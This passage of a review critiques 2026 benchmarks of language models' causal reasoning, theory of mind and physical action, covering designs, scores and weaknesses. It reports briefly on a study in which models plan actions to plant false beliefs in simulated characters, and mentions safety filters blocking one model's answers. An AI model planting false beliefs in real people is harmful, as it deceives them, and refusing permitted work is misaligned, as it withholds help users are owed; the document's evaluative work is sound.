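Some models tend to avoid definite answers. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a set of 100 counterfactual claims that models could label valid, invalid or conditional. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" for 92% of the ambiguous claims. It scored only 20% on the invalid claims, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. "It depends" is often a reasonable reply to a counterfactual question, as the range from 0 to 60% in the hospital example shows. When a test allows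 only yes or no, a model that would otherwise reply "it depends" has to pick one.

Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, so a model that answers directly has no room to work through the problem. In earlier experiments on CounterBench, models scored higher when they were guided through the steps. But a model with reasoning turned on can think before answering, so the prompt alone doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still scored near 50% in that setting. The tester should check the logs to confirm that the models reasoned.

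Until someone has done these checks, the CounterBench scores are weak evidence about the models' causal reasoning in either direction.

### Caliper and WhatIfBench

For Caliper, another test from 2026, Yu and Zhou removed the familiar words from existing questions. WhatIfBench, also from 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach, using open questions that models answer in essays.

| | Caliper (June) | WhatIfBench (August) |
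|---|---|---|
| Questions | Existing yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, with names replaced by symbols | 220 open "what if" questions |
| Grader | Fixed answer key | GPT-5.4 |
| Main result | Large models lose 7 to 30 points on average, depending on the benchmark | Six models score 52 to 65 out of 100 |

#### Caliper

Yu and Zhou replaced variable names with symbols, such as "smoking" with X₁ and "cancer" with X₂, and kept the numbers the same. If a model works from the causal structure, the change should not affect its answers. They tested 14 open-weight models, five small and nine large.

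On CLADDER's questions about interventions, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points for the small models and 6.7 for the large ones. The small models' accuracy did not fall on questions about association. It fell most on topics where people tend to have strong beliefs about cause and effect, by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking. This suggests that the models' answers relied partly on prior knowledge of the topic.

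One CLADDER question is whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol. Patients assigned a drug are more likely than other patients to have low cholesterol (76% against 71%) and much less likely to have a sister (8% against 48%). Under CLADDER's assumptions for this question, the effect of having a sister is the difference in low cholesterol divided by the difference in having a sister. This is negative (5 / −40), so the answer is no. Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly with 98.8% confidence, but when "having" was replaced with X₃, it switched to yes with 54.7% confidence. Its first answer probably relied on how implausible it is that sisters affect cholesterol.

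But the renaming damaged some of the questions. In the coffee example, "drinking" became X₂ while "drink coffee" stayed as it was, so answering required guessing that "X₂ coffee" meant the same thing. Another question, as printed, gives figures for freckles under the name X₃ but then asks about X₂, which is part of the treatment's name, so the original answer no longer applies. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar but argue that it can't be the main cause of the drop, because the drop disappears on questions that used nonsense words from the start. That argument is weak, since the models that gave varied answers to those questions scored near chance even before the renaming, so their accuracy could not fall much further.

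Yu and Zhou also replaced every noun with a symbol in CRASS and e-CARE, two sets of everyday causal questions. The large models' scores fell by an average of 29.6 points on CRASS and 18 on e-CARE. These drops are weak evidence of poor causal reasoning, because many of the questions cannot be answered without knowing what the nouns were. A question about a glass falling on concrete, for example, becomes one about X₁ falling on X₂, which nobody could answer. Yu and Zhou did not test people, so it is unknown how many points people would have lost.

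The models also had to answer without writing out steps. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, lost 3.2 points on CLADDER and 15.7 on CRASS, about half as much as the other large models. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that the problem may be even smaller in newer systems. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.1% on CLADDER's nonsense-word questions and 95.2% on those whose causal links contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary questions. It can't have got those scores by recalling familiar facts, though it could have used numerical shortcuts.

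*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs neither renaming nor an answer key. The model answers a question, then a version with one change, then a version with the change undone. If it answers 12 for three boxes of four pens and 15 for three boxes of five, it should answer 12 again when the question goes back to four. Most of the small models tested were more accurate than consistent on GSM8K math problems, but more consistent than accurate on a set of programming problems. A model can pass by copying its first answer, so a strict version of the test has to hide that answer from it.

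#### WhatIfBench

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces a very different kind of question, one with many reasonable answers, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Wang and colleagues collected 611 candidate questions from sources including the xkcd "What If" site and alternate-history forums, and kept 220.

GPT-5.4 grades each essay in two ways. It breaks the essay into claims, maps the causal links between them, and judges whether the text supports each link. For example, a link would count as supported if the essay said that without smartphones fewer people would use mobile internet, so ride-hailing apps would appear later, but not if it merely mentioned both changes. GPT-5.4 also scores the essay from 1 to 10 on several criteria written for that question, such as whether it sticks to the premise and covers the important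 mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two parts.

| Model | Causal links | Criteria | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models reason in absolute terms. If GPT-5.4 extracts a link that the essay never claimed and then judges it unsupported, the essay loses points for the grader's mistake. A false link can also count as supported, because this part of the score depends on what the essay expresses, not on whether it is true. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

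Relying on GPT-5.4 as the only grader is another problem, especially because the winning model comes from the same company. Chang and Geng found that the choice of judge could change the verdict on a model. When GPT-4o was the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to distinguish good criticism of its answers from bad, but GPT-5.2 rated the same responses as largely giving in to pressure. Having people or several other models regrade a sample of the essays would show whether the ranking depends on the grader.

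WhatIfBench comes closer than CLADDER to the way people use causal reasoning in history or policy, where nobody supplies a causal graph. Caliper's grading is more objective, but its questions are narrower. Neither lets a model find out what is true by trying something.

### Tests in which the system chooses its own experiments

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated laboratory in which an AI agent can run experiments. The agent gets records of crystals' properties, such as temperature, radiation and resonance frequency. A hidden set of equations, new for each problem, determines how the properties affect one another.

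The agent can run up to a fixed number of experiments, adjusting some properties of one crystal to see how its other properties respond. It then has to predict the frequency of a second crystal that it can't adjust, and state which properties affect which. Yang and colleagues score the prediction and the causal graph separately. They score the graph using F1, which combines the share of claimed arrows that are correct with the share of real arrows that the agent found, and is 1 for a perfect graph.

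| GPT-5.2, high reasoning, six variables | Correct predictions | F1 for the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Records and its own experiments | 80% | 0.80 |

When given only records, GPT-5.2 usually predicted the frequency but got much of the graph wrong. Yang and colleagues see this as a gap between predicting and understanding, but the design of the task explains part of it. The agent can see every property of the second crystal except its frequency, so it needs only the equation for frequency, not the arrows among the other properties. A good statistical fit to the records can be enough. The graph is therefore the better measure of causal discovery, and the agent's graphs were much more accurate when it ran its own experiments. Its predictions seemed to get worse, but that result is less certain because each condition had at most about 50 problems.

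The agents also stopped too soon, typically leaving about half of their experiments unused. In failed runs, they often settled on an explanation that contradicted their own data. Accuracy on four-variable problems rose from 48% to 60% when they had to check their explanation against the data. With so few problems, that gain could easily be due to chance, but the check takes little extra work and is worth testing on more problems.

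When Yang and colleagues gave the smaller GPT-5-mini a record of well-chosen experiments instead of letting it choose its own, it predicted 90% of frequencies correctly on four-variable problems, but its causal graphs got worse.

*ReplaySCM* (2026) separates designing an experiment from finding the causal model. It describes tasks in which GPT-5.4 received a causal model and had to propose a different one, along with an intervention that would tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 84% of cases in one setting and 96% in another, and its interventions were close to the best possible. Most of its alternatives changed only one variable, and having a model to start from removed most of the search. GPT-5.4 could evidently design a good experiment once it had clear hypotheses, whereas agents in CausaLab had to come up with the hypotheses as well.

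In both studies, the researchers told the system to investigate. Whether an agent would run experiments unprompted depends on how it sets its own goals.

### The strongest evidence for causal reasoning

The best results for current models come from a test of data analysis. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates a causal graph and equations, uses them to produce a table of data, and has a language model write a story around the data. The system being tested gets the story and the data but not the equations, and it can write and run code. The tasks cover all three of Pearl's levels.

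In one example, farmers receive a subsidy that encourages them to irrigate. Soil permeability affects both whether they irrigate and how much soil they lose to erosion, but nobody has measured it. The system has to identify which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation, or whether adjustment can work at all. Comparing farms that irrigate with farms that don't would repeat the mistake from the hospital example. The adjustment formula can't be used either, because it requires permeability data.

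Some of the questions can't be answered from the available information, and for these the system gets credit only if it abstains. This makes guessing from general knowledge much less useful. Leban and colleagues also changed the stories and variable names without changing the underlying problem, and found that results were stable.

On the pass-or-fail tasks in the 100-task exam, GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.1% over three runs. The next best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored about 81%. Astra passed each of these tasks at least once, and 94.1% of them all three times. A model probably could not do this by comparing two percentages or recalling familiar facts.

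Only about 34 tasks were pass-or-fail, so scores on them are quite uncertain. If a system gets 33 of 34 right, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 85% to over 99%. Astra did not lead on tasks that required numerical estimates, where its typical error was slightly larger than that of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Some of the other scores understate what the models can do. Claude Fable 5.1's 68.6%, for example, includes cases in which its provider's safety filters blocked the answer.

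The code that generates CausalDS is public, so later models may learn the patterns in its tasks, as they could have with CLADDER. The variety of the tasks should make that harder. For now, its results are good evidence that the strongest current models can reason causally when given a description of the situation and relevant data. They are weaker evidence that models can discover a mechanism from scratch, because the models can analyse the data but can't run new experiments. CausaLab tests that skill, but the strongest model in its published results is GPT-5.2, which newer systems have overtaken.

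### How to build a better test

Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping the program that generates the questions private so that models can't learn its patterns from published examples. This would reduce contamination but wouldn't fix badly designed questions, because a model that has never seen CLADDER can still think to compare two percentages.

They also suggest testing a simple model as a baseline, which takes little compute and would be most useful before a benchmark's release. A 100% score on collider bias from a forest of decision trees would have shown CLADDER's designers that those answers depended only on the wording.

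A more direct remedy is to include many questions on which the obvious shortcut gives the wrong answer, as in the hospital example. If half the questions in a test reversed the effect this way, a model that only compared overall rates would score 50%, while one that adjusted correctly would still get everything right. Designers could then use a simple model to look for new shortcuts and add questions on which those fail too.

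Interactive tests are harder to pass by exploiting shortcuts in the wording, because the evidence depends on which experiments the system chooses. They are also slower and more expensive, and a low score is harder to interpret. An agent in CausaLab can fail because it chose poor experiments, drew the wrong conclusion or stopped too early. Testers can partly separate these causes by also giving the agent a fixed set of good experiments, and by scoring its causal graph as well as its prediction.

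A scorecard row also needs a human baseline, which could depend heavily on the choice of task. Many adults would probably misread the hospital's figures of 58% and 70%, so GPT-6 Astra may already be well ahead of most people on such problems. But the same adults can find out why a lamp doesn't work by changing the bulb and trying another socket. A fair comparison would give people and AI systems both kinds of problem.

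## Measuring theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. People act partly on their beliefs, even false ones, so someone with this ability can predict that a friend who wasn't told that a meeting had moved will go to the wrong café.

Language models' results on tests of theory of mind are hard to reconcile. GPT-5 earned full marks for this ability on Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard, but on another test it was much better at telling what an uninformed person knows than at predicting what that person will do.

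### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to study when children begin to understand other people's beliefs. In its best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move it.

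The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If she had watched Anne move the marble to the box, she would look there, and a child who thought only about where the marble is would also say "the box". Young children tend to say "the box" even when Sally was out of the room. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in their review chapter, *Understanding Large Language Models*, that a theory of mind develops between the ages of four and six.

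The Sally-Anne story is usually new to a child, but a language model's training data probably contains many retellings of it. The right answer in these is almost always the object's original location, so a model could learn that rule and pass without tracking what Sally saw. A tester can detect this by adding stories in which the character watches the object being moved, because the rule then gives the wrong answer.

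In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used 192 passages with this control. In half of them, a character sees someone move an object, and in the other half the character doesn't see the move. The last sentence of each passage is about where the character "thinks" the object is or "looks for" it, and it stops just before naming the place. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the old and new locations.

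The best of the small open models tested, Olmo2 13b, beat chance on false beliefs after its main training only when the sentence contained "thinks". With "looks for", it did worse than chance. Its accuracy on "thinks" sentences also fell suddenly late in training for characters who had seen the object being moved. The model had apparently learned to treat "thinks" as a sign that someone is mistaken. That is a reasonable guess in ordinary English, where "Dave thinks the book is in the drawer" often implies that it isn't, but on this test it lets the model answer false-belief questions correctly without tracking what the character saw.

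Rivière and colleagues also made the last sentence about the person who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. Olmo2 13b's answers still depended on whether the other character had seen the move. Later training made the model better at false beliefs in "looks for" sentences, so some of the weakness was temporary. A model of this size is poor evidence about the strongest systems of 2026, but the experiment shows that a model can get false-belief items right partly because of a single verb.

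### The dispute over GPT-4

The debate began with older models. Michal Kosinski tested models on 40 new false-belief tasks, which they could not have memorised. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks. In results published in 2024, GPT-4 did about as well as six-year-old children. James Strachan and colleagues reported the same year that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and beat them on tests of irony and other non-literal language.

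Strachan and colleagues took their tasks from earlier research, and Keller and Eisenmann note that GPT-4's training data probably included those tasks. GPT-4 did less well in two other studies. It scored about 10 percentage points below people on ToMBench, a set of questions that Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote from scratch. Max van Duijn and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pass a harder version of the Sally-Anne test, about what one character thinks another believes, but did not always pass when they reworded it.

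Tomer Ullman had raised a more basic objection in 2023, using what amounts to a perturbation test. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still often answered as if the label had fooled them. He concluded that language models probably had no theory of mind.

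The models may have failed because they didn't infer what the person could see. To solve the changed task, a model must first infer that a person can see through a transparent bag, then work out what the person believes. In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the story explained what the transparency meant. In those cases, the models could apparently reason about the belief once they had that information.

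This reply explains the errors, but they can still do harm, because a system that misjudges what people can see will also misjudge their beliefs and give users wrong answers. Whether the system lacks knowledge about transparent objects or cannot represent beliefs matters more to developers, who would fix the two problems differently.

Ullman's examples also involved a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. In *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly for 98% of newly written stories about beliefs. This result makes it unlikely that the best current models are generally unable to follow false beliefs. But it is only indirect evidence of how they handle changes like Ullman's, because testing those requires matched pairs of stories that differ in a single detail.

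### What Mary knows and what she does

The sample question for theory of mind in Hendrycks and colleagues' scorecard is about a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside. Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The system has to say whether she probably knows about the mould, and the correct answer is no.

The scorecard credits the question to the paper that introduced FANToM, a benchmark about conversations among several people, but the wording matches a story from another benchmark, *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024). SimpleToM has two more questions about Mary, which the scorecard leaves out. The table gives the accuracy of four of the weaker models on each type of question across all the stories. Guessing would score 50%.

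| Question, with the right answer | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | Qwen2.5-14B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does Mary know about the mould? (no) | 36.5% | 87.2% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Will she pay or report the mould? (pay) | 7.6% | 23.6% | 35.3% | 40.6% |
| She paid. Was that reasonable? (yes) | 29.1% | 16.7% | 15.5% | 22.3% |

Stronger models had the same problem. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added later, all scored above 95% on questions about what the character knows, but their scores fell by at least 30% on questions about what the character would do. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, did better than most, predicting 84.1% of actions correctly.

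Scores far below 50% are more informative than scores near it, because a model that guessed would be right about half the time. GPT-4o mini called Mary's purchase unreasonable, or made the equivalent mistake, in 78% of the stories. It seems to have judged the characters by what the reader knows instead of what they know.

The benchmark's quality checks make another explanation unconvincing, which is that a model trained on a lot of fiction may expect Mary to find the mould because details in stories usually matter later. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories about situations such as buying used goods with hidden flaws. Gu and colleagues kept only the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. Among other things, the annotators checked whether the expected action fits someone who doesn't know the secret.

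The benchmark has a weakness, because the main character in its stories never has the key information. A model could score 100% on the first question by always answering "no", and 100% on the third by always calling the action reasonable. Part of the gap between these two scores could therefore reflect a habit of answering "no" to both questions. Stories in which Mary had already opened the can would control for this, because she would then know about the mould and probably report it.

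This also makes the mouldy chips a weak example for a scorecard. GPT-4 answers more than 95% of such questions correctly but gets no points for theory of mind from Hendrycks and colleagues, so something else must account for the difference between its score and GPT-5's. To earn the two points, a system must match human accuracy on both FANToM and ToMBench. GPT-4 falls short on ToMBench, which would be enough to explain its zero.

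Both benchmarks consist of questions for an observer. GPT-5 could therefore earn full marks without having to predict whether Mary would pay.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that most theory of mind benchmarks are broken because they test only whether a system can correctly report or predict another agent's beliefs and behaviour. They call this literal theory of mind and distinguish it from functional theory of mind, which means using that understanding to choose suitable actions.

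Someone playing rock-paper-scissors might notice that the opponent always plays rock, say so when asked, and keep playing scissors. This player has literal but not functional theory of mind. An AI assistant has the same problem if it can say which colleagues missed a meeting but doesn't tell them what was decided unless asked.

The functional kind is hard to test mainly because an action can fail for many reasons. The rock-paper-scissors player may have forgotten that paper beats rock. An assistant may know whom to tell but be unable to operate the email program. A literal question has fewer of these complications, so it is still useful for finding the cause of a failure. Three studies from 2026 require models to act on beliefs, and each handles the complications differently.

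#### A word-matching game

In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a game called EAST. Each copy gets a profession and the same four words in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. The solution is a Schelling point, a choice that stands out to both players because each expects the other to make it.

In one game the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on what each player knows.

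| What the players know | Expected word |
|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | "stitches", which suits both |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the partner | "scalpel" |
| Neither knows the other's profession | "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either |

In the asymmetric version, the surgeon can't know that "fabric" or "stitches" would appeal to the tailor. The tailor has to realise this and choose the surgeon's word, and the surgeon has to expect that. A model that picks the word that best fits its own profession will fail all three versions.

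Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in ten scenarios, three states of knowledge and three styles of prompt, a total of 1,260 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the expected word nearly every time, whether both players or only one knew the other's profession. When only one knew, most other models found it in only about 20% to 30% of games. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word one time in 16, or about 6%, so even these models did better than guessing.

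When neither player knew the other's profession, most models scored between 10% and 30% with a prompt that told them to think about what the other player knew. With more general prompts, they almost always failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled unless it got the more specific prompt. Models usually failed by choosing a word connected with their own profession, which their partner could not know.

It is less obvious that people would choose "bicycle". The tailor sees two words unrelated to tailoring, and the surgeon sees two unrelated to surgery. Either might pick "stitches" because it links the other words. A player might also choose the first word in alphabetical order. That strategy is sensible and happens to give "bicycle" here, but it could count as a mistake in another scenario. Rocca and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how often human pairs would find the expected word.

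Gemini 3.1 Pro's advantage is also hard to interpret because the same model wrote the scenarios. Its associations determined which word seemed to suit both professions, and in the game it only had to match a copy of itself. It was the only frontier model tested, and the others were a lightweight Gemini model and open models with at most 31 billion parameters.

Each combination of model, knowledge and prompt had only ten games. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval. The large differences between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weakest models are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences may be.

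The models' written reasoning suggests what went wrong. In asymmetric games that failed, the models most often ignored or misstated what the other player knew. In many others, they described both players' knowledge correctly and still chose different words. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this analysis too, and Rocca and colleagues have not yet measured how often people would agree with it.

#### Household tasks with private information

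*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents, nearly always two or three, in a simulated home. Each agent can enter only certain rooms, has some private information and can send a limited number of messages. One agent might know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. To succeed, the first agent has to realise that its partner doesn't know this and send the information in time.

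The tasks use an operator K for knowledge, so that K_B(φ) means that agent B knows the fact φ. If φ is "the fridge is open", then

$$K_A(K_B(\phi))$$

means that A knows that B knows the fridge is open. The 300 tasks involve up to three nested levels. A task counts as completed when all the objects are in the required state. Each agent also has to answer questions afterwards, such as what state another agent thinks the fridge is in. The benchmark therefore measures functional and literal theory of mind on the same tasks.

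Juneja and colleagues first gave agents all the private information and discarded every task the agents still couldn't complete, to rule out failures caused by clumsy navigation. They also made a harder set of tasks by showing the task-writing program more examples that current models had failed. The table gives the average success rate over three runs per task.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
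|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

Juneja and colleagues emphasise that none of the seven models they tested completed any hard task in all three runs, although the models averaged 45% on the belief questions. This adds little information beyond the average success rates, because a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time would succeed in all three runs on only about 0.03% of tasks if the runs are independent.

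The averages for the hard tasks show a large gap between answering and acting, but the standard tasks do not show it consistently. On those, both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they answered the belief questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 did equally well at both. The belief questions also became easier on the hard tasks, where Gemini Pro's score on them more than doubled. This may be because agents that achieve less leave fewer changes to track. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which tasks and questions the benchmark contains.

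The results are also less precise than one would expect from a benchmark of 300 tasks. Each set has 150 tasks, but the published percentages and standard errors fit only 40 scored tasks per set. DeepSeek came last on the standard tasks and first on the hard ones, probably by chance. Some of its runs also didn't finish and were counted as failures.

Juneja and colleagues read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In seven, an agent withheld a crucial fact until a partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its physical job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know found out. In another four, agents wasted their limited messages, for example by writing to someone they couldn't reach. Some of these are clear failures to consider what a partner knows, but wasted messages could equally be a failure to plan.

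#### Creating a belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the Sally-Anne test. The model must make a character hold a given belief by moving objects and directing characters between rooms, without telling anyone anything.

Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can put the machine in the kitchen, send Liam in to see it, send him out, and then move the machine to the lobby while he is elsewhere. Harder goals involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or combine up to three such goals. Each of the 120 goals was set in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600 tasks.

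Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about what the characters believed. To pass this version, a model had to answer every question correctly. The percentages below come from their counts for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered all the questions | Created the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
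| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0% | 0.2% |

Most models were better at answering questions than at acting, as Riemer and colleagues' argument would predict. GPT-5 did not show this gap. It had the lowest question score of the four stronger models and by far the highest score for acting, so the gap is not a fixed property of language models.

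GPT-5's answers also didn't predict its actions well. It created the required beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of the tasks whose questions it had answered incorrectly. One reason may be that a model that acts can choose a simpler sequence of events than the one it would have to follow when answering questions about a story.

Slater and colleagues also tested 40 people, who each did 15 tasks. GPT-5 was the only model that outperformed them. The comparison is not quite even, because people used a visual interface in which they dragged characters and objects, and those who failed two easy practice tasks could not take part. People's success varied less between settings than any of the stronger models' did. A model that had learned a general way of handling beliefs should do about as well when the coffee machine is in a hotel as when it is in a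 hospital.

The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them and have no plans of their own. The simple rule that people believe what they last saw is enough to track their beliefs. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can plan with this rule, but weaker evidence that it could anticipate what a suspicious colleague would do.

Both people and models were better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues find this mildly reassuring, since creating false beliefs is more likely to be harmful. But the result may only mean that deception takes more steps. The model has to show Liam something to give him a true belief, but it must also hide something to give him a false one.

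### Reading minds from pictures

People often infer what others believe from where they look and what blocks their view, so a few benchmarks use pictures or video. MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM cover beliefs and intentions, mostly in household scenes. MOMENTS uses video and covers a wider range of mental states.

CoMMET uses illustrated stories modelled on a set of tests for children. Its 591 stories cover seven kinds of mental state, including desires, emotions and knowledge, as well as moral judgement. The system being tested answers in its own words as the story unfolds, and a story counts as correct only if every answer is right. Some stories can be solved from the text alone. On these, shown with their pictures, people scored 81.0%, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 92.5%. On stories that also required information from the pictures, the scores fell to 52.0%, 53.6% and 62.5% respectively.

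People could score higher than they did here. Chen and colleagues attribute many of the participants' mistakes to overthinking a story or missing a detail. Some of the human percentages for individual categories could also come from as few as eight answers. The models' higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the models understand others better than people do.

One picture story is closer to everyday life than the story of Sally's marble. Marie asks her father for "the big cookie". Of the three cookies in the kitchen, he can see only the small one and the medium one from where he stands, so he will pack the medium one. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted that he would pack the largest. When they were told that he had packed the medium one, their explanation was that the big one might be too large for a snack.

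This could be a failure of vision instead of theory of mind. On stories about what someone can perceive, GPT-5.4 scored at least 95% when the text contained everything it needed, but 53.6% when some of the information was only in a picture. People's scores also fell, from 87.5% to 68.8%. A model that can't tell from a drawing that a shelf is out of the father's sight has no basis for inferring that he is unaware of the largest cookie. Asking which cookies he can see would separate the two explanations.

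### One ability or several

Giving theory of mind a single row makes sense only if these tests measure the same thing, which is doubtful even for people. Rivière and colleagues cite research showing that the false-belief task has limited convergent validity, meaning that people who do well on it do not reliably do well on other tests of the same ability. The task is also a limited predictor of the behaviour it should predict. Some researchers have therefore questioned whether theory of mind is a coherent ability.

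Weak correlations can result from the tests themselves. Nearly every adult passes the Sally-Anne test, and scores that barely vary tend to correlate weakly with other scores. Many of the tests also require memory and language, and a person may fail for lack of either. But these explanations don't justify a general score, because a test that can't distinguish between adults is a poor measure of how well they understand their colleagues.

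Models' scores on CoMMET look more consistent. The seven models ranked almost identically on the stories that needed pictures and those that didn't, with a rank correlation of 0.96. That could mean both sets measure one ability, but it could also reflect the wide range of models, from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5's results in Slater and colleagues' study are harder to explain with a single ability, because its success at answering questions about a task did so little to predict its success at acting.

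A model's failure has at least three possible explanations. The model may lose track of who believes what, as many models seemed to do in the word-matching game. It may lack knowledge about the world, such as the fact that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. Or it may have the right belief available but use it only when something in the task draws attention to it.

The evidence for the last explanation is fairly strong. GPT-5 often mispredicted the actions of characters like Mary even when it could say what they knew, but it did well in Slater and colleagues' tasks, where the instructions specified the beliefs to create. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled the hardest version of the word game much better when prompted to think about what the other player knew. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so a direct test would have to change one thing at a time.

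A tester could use the story about Mary for this, asking what she will do next and then repeating the question after adding that nobody can see into a closed can. If the model's answer improved, that would suggest it had lacked this knowledge about the world. If the answer improved only after the tester first asked whether Mary knew about the mould, the model probably could track her belief but hadn't done so. If the model got even that question wrong after being told about the can, it would be failing to track her belief.

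The tester would also need a version in which Mary opens the can and looks inside before she reaches the cashier. Without it, a model could pass by always predicting that people will pay.

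## Measuring action in a physical world

Researchers disagree about whether a test of general intelligence should include physical action. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical action as separate from the mind, but others hold that perceiving, acting and correcting mistakes form a single ability. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, takes this view and traces it partly to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that a robot could act competently by responding continually to its surroundings, without an elaborate internal model of the world.

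Burnell and colleagues include motor control but separate it from deciding which action to take. That division works for pressing a button, where the decision comes first and the movement is trivial, but less well for opening a tight jar. A person twists the lid, feels it slip, changes grip and twists again, and couldn't have made all of those decisions before starting.

The word "embodied" adds to the confusion because researchers use it for answering questions about physical scenes, planning with ready-made movements, and controlling a robot directly.

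### Answering questions about physical scenes

Some tests ask a system to choose an action without carrying it out, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' picture question about a suitcase's zip. These tests are cheap to run and easy to score, but the system never has to deal with the results of its choice, such as a zip that sticks halfway.

A model can choose the right action and still fail to carry it out. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot that must use the tile from its own collection that matches the one its opponent has just played. Astra chose the matching tile in an episode they describe, but it completed the task in none of its 50 attempts. The best specialised robot program completed it 90% of the time. A quiz about which tile to take would not have revealed Astra's weakness.

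### Planning with ready-made movements

In a planning test, the system chooses from a list of actions such as "open the fridge", and other software carries out the movements. This makes sense when the test is meant to measure something other than physical skill. EnactToM, for example, used a simulated home to test whether agents shared what they knew.

Giving a system ready-made movements can remove the decisions that a test of physical action is meant to measure. One example in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* is the command clean-table(). A system that can call this command doesn't have to choose a tool, wipe the surface or adjust its grip. The survey therefore recommends reporting a system's score together with the actions and tools it was given.

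Extra information can have a similar effect. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an AI coding agent completed 84.9% of its LIBERO tasks when it could read the simulator's internal data about the scene, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

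Language models also controlled a robot arm in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues report that these models made progress on parts of LIBERO tasks but completed at most 5.5% of the tasks. Because the two studies differ in more than the available data, the gap between their results doesn't measure the value of that data alone, but it does show that a LIBERO score means little without a description of the setup.

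### Controlling a simulated robot

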